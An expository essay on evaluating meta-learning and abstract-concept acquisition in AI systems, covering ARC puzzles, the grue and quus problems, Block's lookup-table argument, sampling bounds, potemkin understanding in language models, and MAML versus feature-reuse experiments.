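# Testing whether a learning system has learned to learn or grasped an abstract concept

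## Tasks, concepts and ways of learning

Researchers usually judge a machine-learning system by its score on a test suite, a fixed collection of problems with known answers. It is hard to tell from this score whether the system has learned to learn, meaning that practice on earlier problems has made it faster or better at learning to solve new ones. It is also hard to tell whether the system has grasped an abstract concept, such as "same" or "inside", well enough to apply it to things unlike any it has encountered. Both are hard to judge because they concern cases that nobody has tried yet.

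The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a well-known set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle has a few demonstrations and a test grid. Each demonstration is a pair of coloured grids, one before and one after some change, while the test grid comes without its "after" grid. The solver has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and produce the missing grid, and only an exact match counts. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models normally receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

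*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes an easy puzzle in this format. The input is a row of coloured cells, and the output is a single cell with the same colour as the middle cell of the row.

Suppose a system returns the right colour for the test row. We could draw three conclusions from this. The first is that the system solved this grid, and the correct answer is enough to establish this. The second is that it has the concept "middle", which implies that it will also succeed on other inputs, such as longer rows, new colours, columns instead of rows, and perhaps stacks of shapes. The third is that it can learn rules of this kind from a few examples, which implies that it will succeed on other puzzles, most of which have nothing to do with middles. Each conclusion covers many more untried cases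 than the one before it, so it could be wrong in more ways. A program with "take the middle cell" written in by hand would get every such row right but fail on a puzzle about removing shapes. A system that relied on an accidental feature of the test row would get this grid right and perhaps no other.

### Tasks, items and task distributions

A *task* is one problem type with its own rule or goal, and an *item* is one case of it. For example, if the task is to return the middle colour in a row, an item is one particular row with its answer. Anyone who knows the rule can make up as many items as they like. A *test suite* is the fixed collection the testers chose. ARC's original suite has 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, so the solver meets a new task nearly every time.

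A *task distribution* is the population from which tasks come. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with animal photographs. Testing a cat-dog classifier on new photographs of cats and dogs shows whether it merely memorised its training pictures, but gives no information about cats and horses. Telling cats from horses is a separate task, though it belongs to the same distribution of two-animal problems and needs much the same skills, such as finding the animal in the picture and attending to its ears and silhouette. One could list the possible animal pairs, but nobody can list the tasks in ARC's distribution, which is something like "all the puzzles its designers might have thought of".

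### Four overlapping terms

*Few-shot learning* means learning a task from a handful of examples, regardless of how the learner came to need so few. *Transfer learning* means using what was learned on one task or domain to do better on another. For example, a network that has learned to classify photographs in general needs only a small set of X-rays to become useful on those. *In-context learning* means adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

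*Meta-learning* means using many tasks to learn a procedure that makes learning further tasks faster or better. A single system can do meta-learning, few-shot learning, transfer learning and in-context learning at once, which is one reason people confuse them. But a hand-designed algorithm can learn well from a few examples without any meta-learning, and knowledge can transfer from one task to the next without changing how the system learns. A language model may also adapt to its prompt by recognising a task it learned in training.

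Usage in the field is looser than this. A survey, *Meta-Learning* (2018), applies the word to any learning that draws on experience with other tasks, which would include all transfer learning but not simply training on several tasks at once. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) adopts a stricter definition from Tom Schaul and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which experience has to change the learning algorithm itself, and the changed algorithm has to learn better from further data than the old one did. A claim that a system meets the strict definition is more interesting, but harder to support with a test score.

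### The two loops

An ordinary learning algorithm does not improve at learning. *A Perspective View and Survey of Meta-Learning* (Vilalta and Drissi, 2002) points out that running it again on the same data gives the same result every time, because it carries nothing over from one task to the next. Meta-learning places this algorithm, called the *inner loop*, inside a second process, called the *outer loop*. The inner loop learns one task from that task's examples, and the outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the inner loop so that it learns better.

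In an example from Binz and colleagues, a biologist discovers a new insect species, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next one. Each species is a task, and the step from measurements to prediction is the inner loop. With no other knowledge, the natural guess is the average, 14.3 cm. But suppose that average lengths across species follow a bell curve around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals within a species vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The specimens' long lengths are then partly due to chance, so the best prediction is a little closer to 10 cm, about 13.8 cm by Bayes' rule. From the first specimen alone, at 16 cm, the rule gives about 14.2 cm.

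Nobody has to program that correction. In the outer loop, a neural network reads the measurements from one simulated species after another and predicts the next length each time. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve these predictions. At first its outputs are arbitrary and do not improve with more data, so by the usual definition it is not yet a learner. By the end its predictions closely resemble those of Bayes' rule. The weights can then stay frozen, because the network learns about a new species through changes in its internal activity as it reads the measurements. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) credits Sepp Hochreiter with an early network of this kind, which kept improving at new tasks while its weights were held constant. This resembles in-context learning. In less ambitious forms of meta-learning, the outer loop may tune only the inner loop's step size or its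 starting weights.

The Bayesian correction the network has learned works well for species from its training distribution. If three specimens of a species from outside that distribution average 40 cm, the same correction lowers the prediction to about 36 cm, and a plain average would have been more accurate.

### A criterion for learning to learn

Tom Mitchell's standard definition, which Binz and colleagues also use, is that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. Thrun and Pratt gave a similar criterion in *Learning to Learn* (1998), under which a system learns to learn if its performance on each task improves with experience *and* with the number of tasks it has encountered.

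Let $P(m, n)$ be a system's performance on a new task after it has met $n$ other tasks and then seen $m$ examples of the new one. The system learns if $P$ rises with $m$, and it learns to learn if $P$ also rises with $n$ when $m$ is fixed. An ordinary test score gives $P$ for only one pair of $m$ and $n$, and nobody knows the value of $n$ for a large language model.

So a test of the criterion must compare systems of the same kind at two or more values of $n$, the number of earlier tasks, and give each system the same number of examples of each new task. The new tasks must be absent from training and equally hard for every system, since a learner that meets easier tasks later on will appear to be getting better at learning. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the usual arrangement as a split on two levels. The testers keep whole tasks out of training, let the system adapt to each of them from a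 fixed number of examples, and then score it on fresh items from the same task. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that many papers report only that final score and leave readers to work out the speed of adaptation from the graphs.

*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) contains a formal analysis in which results on the training tasks reliably predict results on new ones only if the number of tasks and the number of examples per task are both large enough. A small sample of tasks can be unrepresentative by chance, just as a small sample of examples can. Even with a large sample of tasks, a system may do very badly on some individual task, although one can bound the probability of meeting such a task. In the same analysis, under fairly general conditions, the number of examples that suffices for each task falls as the number of tasks grows.

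*Learning to reinforcement learn* attributes to Thrun and Pratt a version of the criterion based on speed, which requires the system to improve *more rapidly* on each new task than it did on past ones. Psychologists who study whether action video games sharpen attention make a similar distinction. *Learning and Transfer* separates immediate transfer, where trained players beat the others by a constant margin from the first trial of a new task, from learning to learn, where they learn the new task faster. A constant head start raises $P$ for every $m$, so it meets the criterion as first worded but not the version based on speed.

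Speed alone can mislead in the other direction. In the insect example, the Bayesian predictor's expected squared error is about 6.8 after one specimen and 5.6 after two, while for someone who just takes averages it is 8 and then 6. The averager is worse at both points, but improves more with the second specimen because the Bayesian predictor started with less to learn. Whole learning curves, starting from zero examples, are safer evidence than a final score or a slope.

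### Having a concept

An *abstract concept* is a relation or rule that applies whatever the particular objects are. "Same" can hold of two triangles or two tunes.

The better evidence that a system has a concept such as "inside" is that it can apply the concept to objects it has not seen before and use it in different tasks, such as deleting or counting whatever is inside. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because a model may produce the word "inside" for a picture only because captions of similar pictures tend to contain it. Nor is a name necessary, since a person can sort objects by a relation for which he has no word. Recognising familiar instances is also weaker evidence. A network that has seen thousands of red dots in blue squares may pick these out perfectly but fail when the container is a ring of trees. ConceptARC, the collection of simplified ARC puzzles from which the middle-colour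 example comes, therefore varies the objects and tasks for each concept it covers.

Tests can treat having a concept as a matter of degree. People disagree about whether a spoon standing in a cup is inside it, but that doesn't show that they lack the concept. A test can show how wide a range of cases a system can apply "inside" to, and whether it has trouble with the same cases as people do.

### Performance and competence

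Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, which is observed behaviour such as accuracy on a test suite, from *competence*, the general ability that the test is meant to reveal. Either can exceed the other. Beger and colleagues found both cases when they asked AI models to write down their rules as well as their answers.

Performance exceeded competence on the middle-colour puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, produced the correct cell, but its stated rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. For a row with the codes 2, 5, 7, both this rule and "take the middle" give 5. If the row is reordered as 5, 2, 7, the middle is 2, but the model's rule still gives 5. The rule fits all the demonstrations, so it would be unfair to call it an error. But the code numbers are an arbitrary result of how the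 testers typed out the puzzle, so a correct answer that depends on them is not evidence that the model has a concept of "middle".

The opposite case appeared when the models received the puzzles as images. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting and without extra software tools, solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC puzzles as text but 5.6% as images. (People, who saw images, solved 73%.) The 5.6% score clearly understates the model's grasp of the concepts, because a substantial share of the rules that models wrote for the images captured the intended idea, and some of the failures came from misjudging the size of the grid. Still, a rule the model cannot carry out may not amount to full competence.

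Competence can also change after the test, so the distinction matters for safety. Checking a system for dangerous abilities before release shows a developer what it can do that day, but a system that learns may later do what it could not do then. Engineers now aim for such improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes work on programming agents that should get better at handling a body of code over weeks of use. It measures this kind of improvement by comparing a system that keeps its accumulated experience with the same system starting fresh on the same problem. By this measure, the best system tested gained about a quarter of the improvement still open to it, just by keeping its earlier work in its prompt, with no retraining. The paper is about usefulness, but a test that always starts the system fresh would miss the same gain in a harmful skill.

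## Why passing a sample of tasks leaves open what was learned

Suppose a system receives the list 2, 5, 9 and returns 9, 5, 2. It may have reversed the list or sorted it in descending order. For three different numbers, these rules give the same answer only if the list starts in ascending order. For 5, 2, 9, reversing gives 9, 2, 5 and sorting gives 9, 5, 2.

Three different numbers can be put in six orders, and the two rules give the same answer only when the order is ascending. If the testers shuffle each list at random, the rules agree on any one list with probability 1/6 and on all of ten lists with probability $(1/6)^{10}$, about one in 60 million, so ten random lists are almost certainly enough to tell the rules apart. But if the testers write the lists by hand and put the numbers in ascending order out of habit, even a million lists won't tell the rules apart, because none of them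 covers the other five orders.

Shuffling the test lists can expose a system that sorts the numbers instead of reversing them, but if every list has three numbers, it cannot expose one that only swaps the first and last. Swapping and reversing give the same result on any list of three, whatever the order. They can differ on longer lists. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 4, 3, 2, 1 if reversed and 4, 2, 3, 1 if only the ends are swapped.

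### The argument

The general argument has three premises:

1. Any finite set of test items fits several procedures.
2. Some of these procedures give different answers on items outside the set.
3. A score supports only what all the fitting procedures have in common, unless something besides the score rules some of them out.

The first premise holds because a procedure that passes the test would still pass if its answer to an untested question were changed. If there are 20 yes-or-no questions about a concept and a test asks 15 of them, the other five can be answered in $2^5 = 32$ ways. So 32 patterns of answers get full marks, but only one is right on all 20 questions. Most real tasks have no limit on the number of possible items, so there is also no limit on the number of different patterns that would pass.

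The second premise follows from the same construction, since the altered procedure differs from the original on the question we changed. The premise doesn't hold for every pair of procedures. Two sorting programs can take different steps and always return the same list, so no test item can distinguish them.

The third premise is about evidence, and Bayes' rule makes it precise. For two procedures $A$ and $B$,

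$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{score})}{P(B \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score} \mid A)}{P(\text{score} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both procedures are certain to produce a full score, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought reversing was twice as likely as sorting should still think so after seeing ten ascending lists.

Tests are still useful. A full score eliminates every procedure that would have missed an item, and one well-chosen item can eliminate any particular rival to the intended rule. A system with a full score may have learned that rule, but to conclude that it did, we need some further reason to dismiss the rivals that remain.

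### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem in his 1954 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$.

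The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why "grue" is not a rigged word just because its definition mentions a time. "Bleen" is the counterpart of "grue" with the colours exchanged. Someone whose language had "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen". For that speaker, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical, so we can't tell from their grammar or meaning which words are fit for prediction.

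Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have made many more predictions with it in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this describes how people choose their predicates, and that Goodman did not offer it as an ultimate justification of the choice.

In 1982 Saul Kripke turned a similar puzzle on the rules that a person follows. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Define "quus" by

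$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All of this person's past answers fit both plus and quus. When we ask for 68 + 57, he says 125 and insists that this answer fits what he has always meant by "plus". Kripke's sceptic wants to know which fact about him makes that true. Replying that he learned to count two heaps together doesn't help, because he has also used "count" only finitely many times, and we can invent a deviant reading of "count" too.

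Philosophers still dispute what this shows about meaning, but a tester doesn't need to settle that. Asking "What is 68 + 57?" is enough to distinguish addition from this particular quus. But if we then replace 57 in the definition with a number larger than any in the test, we get a new quus that the test can't distinguish from addition. So we can rule out any rival we think of this way, but not every rival.

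### Simpler rules

Nobody seriously expects a system to compute quus. A rule with an arbitrary exception takes longer to state, and it seems reasonable to treat longer rules as less likely before looking at any scores. One common method is to halve a rule's prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. An exception that adds 20 bits then makes the rule about a million times less likely, which is enough to dismiss it without a test item.

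I think of this as a good reply to quus, but a poor one to the list example.

"Sort in descending order" and "reverse the list" each take about one line of code, so a preference for short rules gives little reason to choose one over the other.

How simple a rule is also depends on the vocabulary used to state it, as the symmetry between "green" and "grue" suggests. Claude Sonnet 4's rule for the middle-colour puzzle, which relied on code numbers, would be bizarre for a person looking at coloured cells, but it is much more natural for a system that receives the cells as digits. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many of the categories entrenched in that writing, which is some reason to expect it to learn "green" rather than "grue". Testers need evidence of how far this goes and can't rely on their own sense of what is simple.

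### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives sensible answers to everything without working any of them out. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions all make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

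Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. His case is harder for a tester than the list example, where a further item could reveal the difference. The machine would also appear to learn. If a judge invented a card game, explained it and started to play, the machine would find sensible moves in one of its stored conversations. So it would pass any few-shot test that could be typed within an hour.

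One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that if there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour holds 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be conceivable to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence.

That reply works against a definition, but a test score is evidence about systems that exist, so we can ignore rivals that could not physically exist. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports a similar point from Copeland and Proudfoot, who read Turing as claiming only that his test works in the actual world. He also reports Dowe and Hájek's proposal to require that a program be of reasonable size, so that it must compress its information about the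 world instead of storing every reply.

The objection from size rules out the full table, but a table of the answers to one test suite is tiny. ARC's grids have at most 900 cells, so one answer grid for each of its 1,000 puzzles would take up less than a megabyte. A system that had seen the answers in training could easily store them, and testers would need fresh items to detect this. A limit on size also doesn't ensure that a system uses the intended rule. A system too small to store its answers has to use something more general, but an unintended rule, such as sorting in descending order, can be general too. Block himself suggests a hybrid of a fairly small table and a set of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. If a user mentioned his father, that program could reply by asking what else came to mind when he thought of his father.

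In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. His moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. In this case, changing the conditions would reveal the problem, since with only one opponent Jones would have no moves to copy.

Philosophers have also disputed the verdict on the full table. McDermott argues that software could produce it by automatically rewriting an intelligent program into a faster form, without people thinking up the replies. If we would credit the original program with mental states, he sees no reason to deny them to the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* contains a different argument, that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, rather than its inner processing. Both arguments concern a machine whose whole range of behaviour is given, whereas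 a tester has only a sample.

### What a random sample can establish

Testers can rule out many rivals without thinking of them, provided they draw the tasks at random. Let $p$ be the share of the task distribution on which a system fails. The chance that it passes $n$ independently drawn tasks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

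because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ passes and no failures. A system that failed more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. The exact bound is about 26% after ten passes, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand.

The bound assumes nothing about how the system works, so it covers lookup tables and grue-like rules as well as ordinary mistakes. Random sampling therefore answers the third premise. Testers can't rule out a procedure that fails on a tenth of the distribution from the score alone, but they can if they also drew the tasks at random.

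That answer holds only for that distribution, though. The same calculation applies to items within one task. If one in every thousand lists is out of order, a system that sorts will pass 100 random lists about 90% of the time, and the testers would need about 3,000 lists for a 95% chance of catching it. Even if they never catch it, the bound is correct, since the system fails on only 0.1% of such lists. But it will fail every time if someone later uses it on lists that are all out of order.

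Real test suites are also often not random samples. For example, if several of ARC's hand-made puzzles came from the same idea, a system may pass or fail them together, so 100 such puzzles provide less evidence than 100 drawn independently.

### Many tasks as well as many items

Suppose a system passes 1,000 random items on each of ten randomly drawn tasks. The bound on its failure rate is 0.3% for each of those tasks. The bound on how often it would fall short on a new task is 26%, because that bound depends almost entirely on the number of tasks drawn, which is only ten, rather than on the 10,000 items.

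The same thing happens with average scores. Let $\sigma_T^2$ be the variance of the system's true success rate from task to task, and $\sigma_I^2$ the average variance from item to item within a task. If the testers use $n$ tasks with $m$ items each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{nm}.$$

Adding items to each task shrinks only the second term. If success rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, ten tasks with 100 items each give a standard error of about 0.1. A thousand tasks with one item each use the same number of items but give a standard error below 0.02.

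A system that is supposed to learn how to learn faces the same problem in its training. Baxter (2011) models this mathematically in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000. A learner's *bias* is the set of candidate rules it considers, written $\mathcal{H}$. The inner loop looks for a good rule within one set, and the outer loop chooses that set from a family of sets, so that it will contain a good rule for each new task. Once the learner has a small but suitable set, it needs far fewer examples of a new task, because it has fewer candidates to tell apart.

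In Baxter's handwriting example, one task is to distinguish "A" from all other characters, another is to distinguish "B", and so on. A preliminary step that removes small rotations helps with every character, but a learner that saw only the "A" task could not tell which of its habits were useful for characters in general. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* points out that the ultimate bias for a single task is one that completely solves it, such as a set containing only the perfect rule for "A", which would be no use for "B".

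Baxter's main theorem compares two errors for each set $\mathcal{H}$. One is $\hat{e}(\mathcal{H})$, the lowest error that rules in the set achieve on the training examples, averaged over $n$ training tasks with $m$ examples each. The other is $e(\mathcal{H})$, the error of the best rule in the set on a task, averaged over the whole task distribution. If $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every set in the family satisfies

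$$e(\mathcal{H}) \le \hat{e}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon.$$

The condition on the number of tasks comes to

$$n \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{8C}{\delta},$$

where $C$ measures how rich the family of sets is. The number of examples per task, $m$, does not appear in it. So within this theorem, no quantity of examples can make up for a shortage of tasks. There is a separate condition on $m$, which requires at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ examples of each task however many tasks there are.

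These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 130,000 tasks even at the smallest possible value of $C$, but far fewer can be enough in practice. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters then worked for learning 2,600 new ones. The exact numbers matter less than the separate roles of tasks and examples, which also appear in the variance formula above.

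The guarantee also applies only to the average error across tasks. If that average is 5%, as many as one task in ten could still have an error of 50%. The guarantee holds only for tasks from the training distribution. For example, a system that has learned to ignore small rotations would have trouble learning to tell whether a picture is hanging straight.

Even a large sample of tasks may not show whether a system learned anything during the test. A system that learned 1,000 tasks on the spot could get the same final score as one that already knew them all. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues therefore want tests to measure learning rate, transfer, how well a system retains its knowledge, and how much old and new knowledge interfere with each other.

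### Why exams work for people

A student who correctly answers a few dozen questions about game theory gets credit for understanding it, even though infinitely many incorrect rules would fit the same answers. If this makes tests of machines invalid, it seems to make school exams invalid too.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why the two cases can differ. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way each time, and a good exam question will reveal the mistake. Examiners can use what they know about human mistakes to dismiss all the other rivals, and this knowledge is the extra information that the third premise requires.

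Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this by considering all the strings of text relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* $f$ labels each string as a valid or invalid use of the concept, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings $S$ such that any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ must be $f^*$. A person who labels every string in a keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. The same is true of a language model if every interpretation it might have is also in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a model instead labels the keystone correctly but mislabels other strings, it has what they call *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages.

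Suppose the only mistakes people make about "reverse the list" are to sort it in descending order or to leave it alone. Then the list 2, 1, 3 is a keystone, because each approach gives a different answer: reversing gives 3, 1, 2, sorting gives 3, 2, 1, and leaving it alone gives 2, 1, 3. But a machine that only swaps the first and last numbers also answers 3, 1, 2. It passes a test that would be enough to show that a person had understood the task, even though it would get any list of four different numbers wrong.

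To find out whether real models behave like this, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven of them on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They collected 3,159 labelled data points in all. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, since a person who can define a haiku clearly can normally recognise one. They then gave the models three kinds of work with each concept:

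- **Classification:** decide whether an example is a true instance. The examples included lines from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts labelled by psychologists.
- **Generation:** produce an instance that meets extra constraints, such as a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse).
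- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, they still failed 40% of the generation questions and 40% of the editing questions. They got a little over a quarter of the classification answers wrong, reported as a *potemkin rate* of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with a rate of 0.23, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 0.62. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

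Stating a definition may be too easy a keystone. A teacher would want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that he understood it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone. This stricter requirement improved results on further examples only modestly.

The comparison with people is weaker, because the researchers did not give people the whole set of questions. They claim that someone who passed the keystone would also pass the other questions, based on examples of failures they judged no such person would make. But some of the generation questions look hard enough that a person who understands the concept could fail them, since designing a game with exactly the right number of Pareto optimal outcomes also takes careful calculation. So the results show a large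 gap between defining a concept and using it, but not how much larger that gap is than the one in people.

A separate test measured the models' consistency by having each one produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then judge its own output in a fresh query. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, the average inconsistency was 0.22, ranging from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. This complicates the formal picture, because a model that calls the same text a slant rhyme when writing and not a slant rhyme when judging doesn't have a single wrong interpretation $f$, and may not have a stable one at all.

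Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that needs no human labels. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice suite, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade the answers in a new query. It also had to grade answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. A grade counted as a potemkin if it did not match whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, on a scale where guessing scores 1. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may approve its own mistakes. But a grader that approved everything would also score 1, so part of the rate may come from careless or lenient grading rather than a missing concept.

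The seven models in the main experiment are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) found that newer models' scores on ARC puzzles fell by 25 to 52 percentage points when the models had to succeed at five different uses of each rule. This stricter standard would lower anyone's score somewhat.

So the comparison with school exams does not show that finite tests of machines are worthless. Block imagined a critic asking how he knew that people were not lookup tables, and he answered by appealing to common sense and to experiments on how people process information. Examiners have that kind of background knowledge about students, along with long experience of their mistakes. Testers could build a comparable record for language models and design keystones around it, but they would have to check it again whenever a new model might make different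 kinds of mistakes.

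## Few-shot and transfer tests on images: fast learning or reused features

The usual test of meta-learning on images is the "$N$-way $K$-shot" task. Testers give the system a small number $K$ of labelled pictures from each of $N$ classes that were absent from training, and the system then has to classify further pictures from those classes. In a 5-way 1-shot task, for example, the system might get one picture each of five new animals, numbered 1 to 5, and have to number other pictures of them. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Testers repeat this with hundreds or thousands of random choices of classes and report the average accuracy.

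Most of the research used two collections of images, Omniglot and miniImageNet. Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 different people. Researchers usually train on 1,200 of the characters and test on the rest. miniImageNet has 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 600 in each class. Researchers train on 64 of the classes and divide the others between tuning and the final test.

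Because the test classes are new, a system can't score well by remembering their labels. But new classes can still look a lot like the training classes. The usual split of Omniglot ignores alphabets, so a test character may come from the same alphabet as characters the system trained on.

### MAML

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, one of the most influential methods for such tests. MAML searches for starting weights from which a network can learn any task in the distribution in a few gradient steps.

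Let $\theta$ be the starting weights and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the network's error on task $i$. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a few labelled examples.
2. For each task, start from $\theta$ and adjust the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error on those examples. This is the inner update, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
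3. Measure the error of the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ on other images from the same task.
4. Change $\theta$ so as to reduce the total of these errors, $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$. This total is the outer objective.

Ordinary training would instead reduce $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, the error before any adaptation. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and its error is $4w^2$ on task A and $(w-1)^2$ on task B. The best weight is then 0 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at $w = 0.2$, closer to A's best weight, because the same distance from the best weight gives four times as much error on A as on B. With a step size of 0.1, however, one inner update moves $w$ 80% of the way to A's best weight but only 20% of the way to B's. MAML therefore settles at $w = 0.8$. The total error there is 2.6 before adaptation, compared with 0.8 for ordinary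 training, but one inner update reduces it to 0.13, compared with 0.42.

Finn and colleagues reported that MAML reached 98.7% accuracy on Omniglot with five new characters and one example of each, and 95.8% with twenty new characters. On miniImageNet, it reached 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. A comparison network, given ordinary training and then *fine-tuning* (further training on the new examples), reached 28.9% and 49.8%. Finn and colleagues presented these scores as evidence of fast adaptation to new tasks, which they called a hallmark of human intelligence.

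There was also more direct evidence from a simpler problem, in which each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift. After training with MAML, a network given a few points from one half of a wave could predict the other half fairly well. It must have learned something about sine waves in general, since those points alone don't determine the rest of the curve. Ordinary training on all the waves together did poorly, because different waves require different outputs for the same input.

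The image scores are harder to interpret. A network could reach them by changing how it processes pictures for each new task. It could also have learned in training to detect features like fur, wheels and curved strokes, so that for a new task it only has to learn which features go with which label. Finn and colleagues themselves mentioned this second possibility and noted that small changes to the last layer might then be enough.

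### Freezing the network

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested which of these was happening. They called the network's last layer the *head* and the four layers before it the *body*. The body turns a picture into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the head turns the features into one of the $N$ labels. The head has to change for every task, because label 1 may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so the test is how much the body changes. It should change a lot during the inner updates if MAML prepares a network for rapid learning, and barely change if the network reuses its features.

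In their first experiment, they trained a network with MAML as usual, then froze some of its layers during the test so that the inner updates could not change them. With nothing frozen, accuracy on miniImageNet was 46.9% with one example per class and 63.1% with five. With the whole body frozen, it was 46.3% and 61.0%. The five-example drop is larger than the variation between training runs, so adapting the body helped a little when there were more examples, but the network kept nearly all of its accuracy without it.

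They also compared the features before and after adaptation, using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds combinations of units in two layers that rise and fall together across the same pictures, and scores the layers' similarity from 0 to 1. Each layer of the body scored above 0.9 when compared with itself before adaptation, while the head scored below 0.5. The bodies of two networks trained with MAML from different random starts had an average similarity of only 0.51, so the inner updates changed the body much less than a fresh training run would have. The pattern was already present a third of the way through training.

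Freezing layers only at test time does not show whether they had to be adapted during training to produce good features. To test this, Raghu and colleagues built ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), a variant of MAML in which the inner updates change only the head, in both training and testing. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on miniImageNet, and slightly higher than MAML on Omniglot. It did at least as well as MAML on three simulated movement tasks, and each training step took less time.

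They then removed the head as well. In this version, called NIL for "no inner loop", the network computes the features of the labelled examples and the new picture. It predicts the picture's label from the examples' labels, counting an example more if its features are closer to the picture's. The network's weights don't change during the test.

| What adapts to the new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
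|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing; examples vote (NIL, after ANIL training) | 48.0% | 62.2% |
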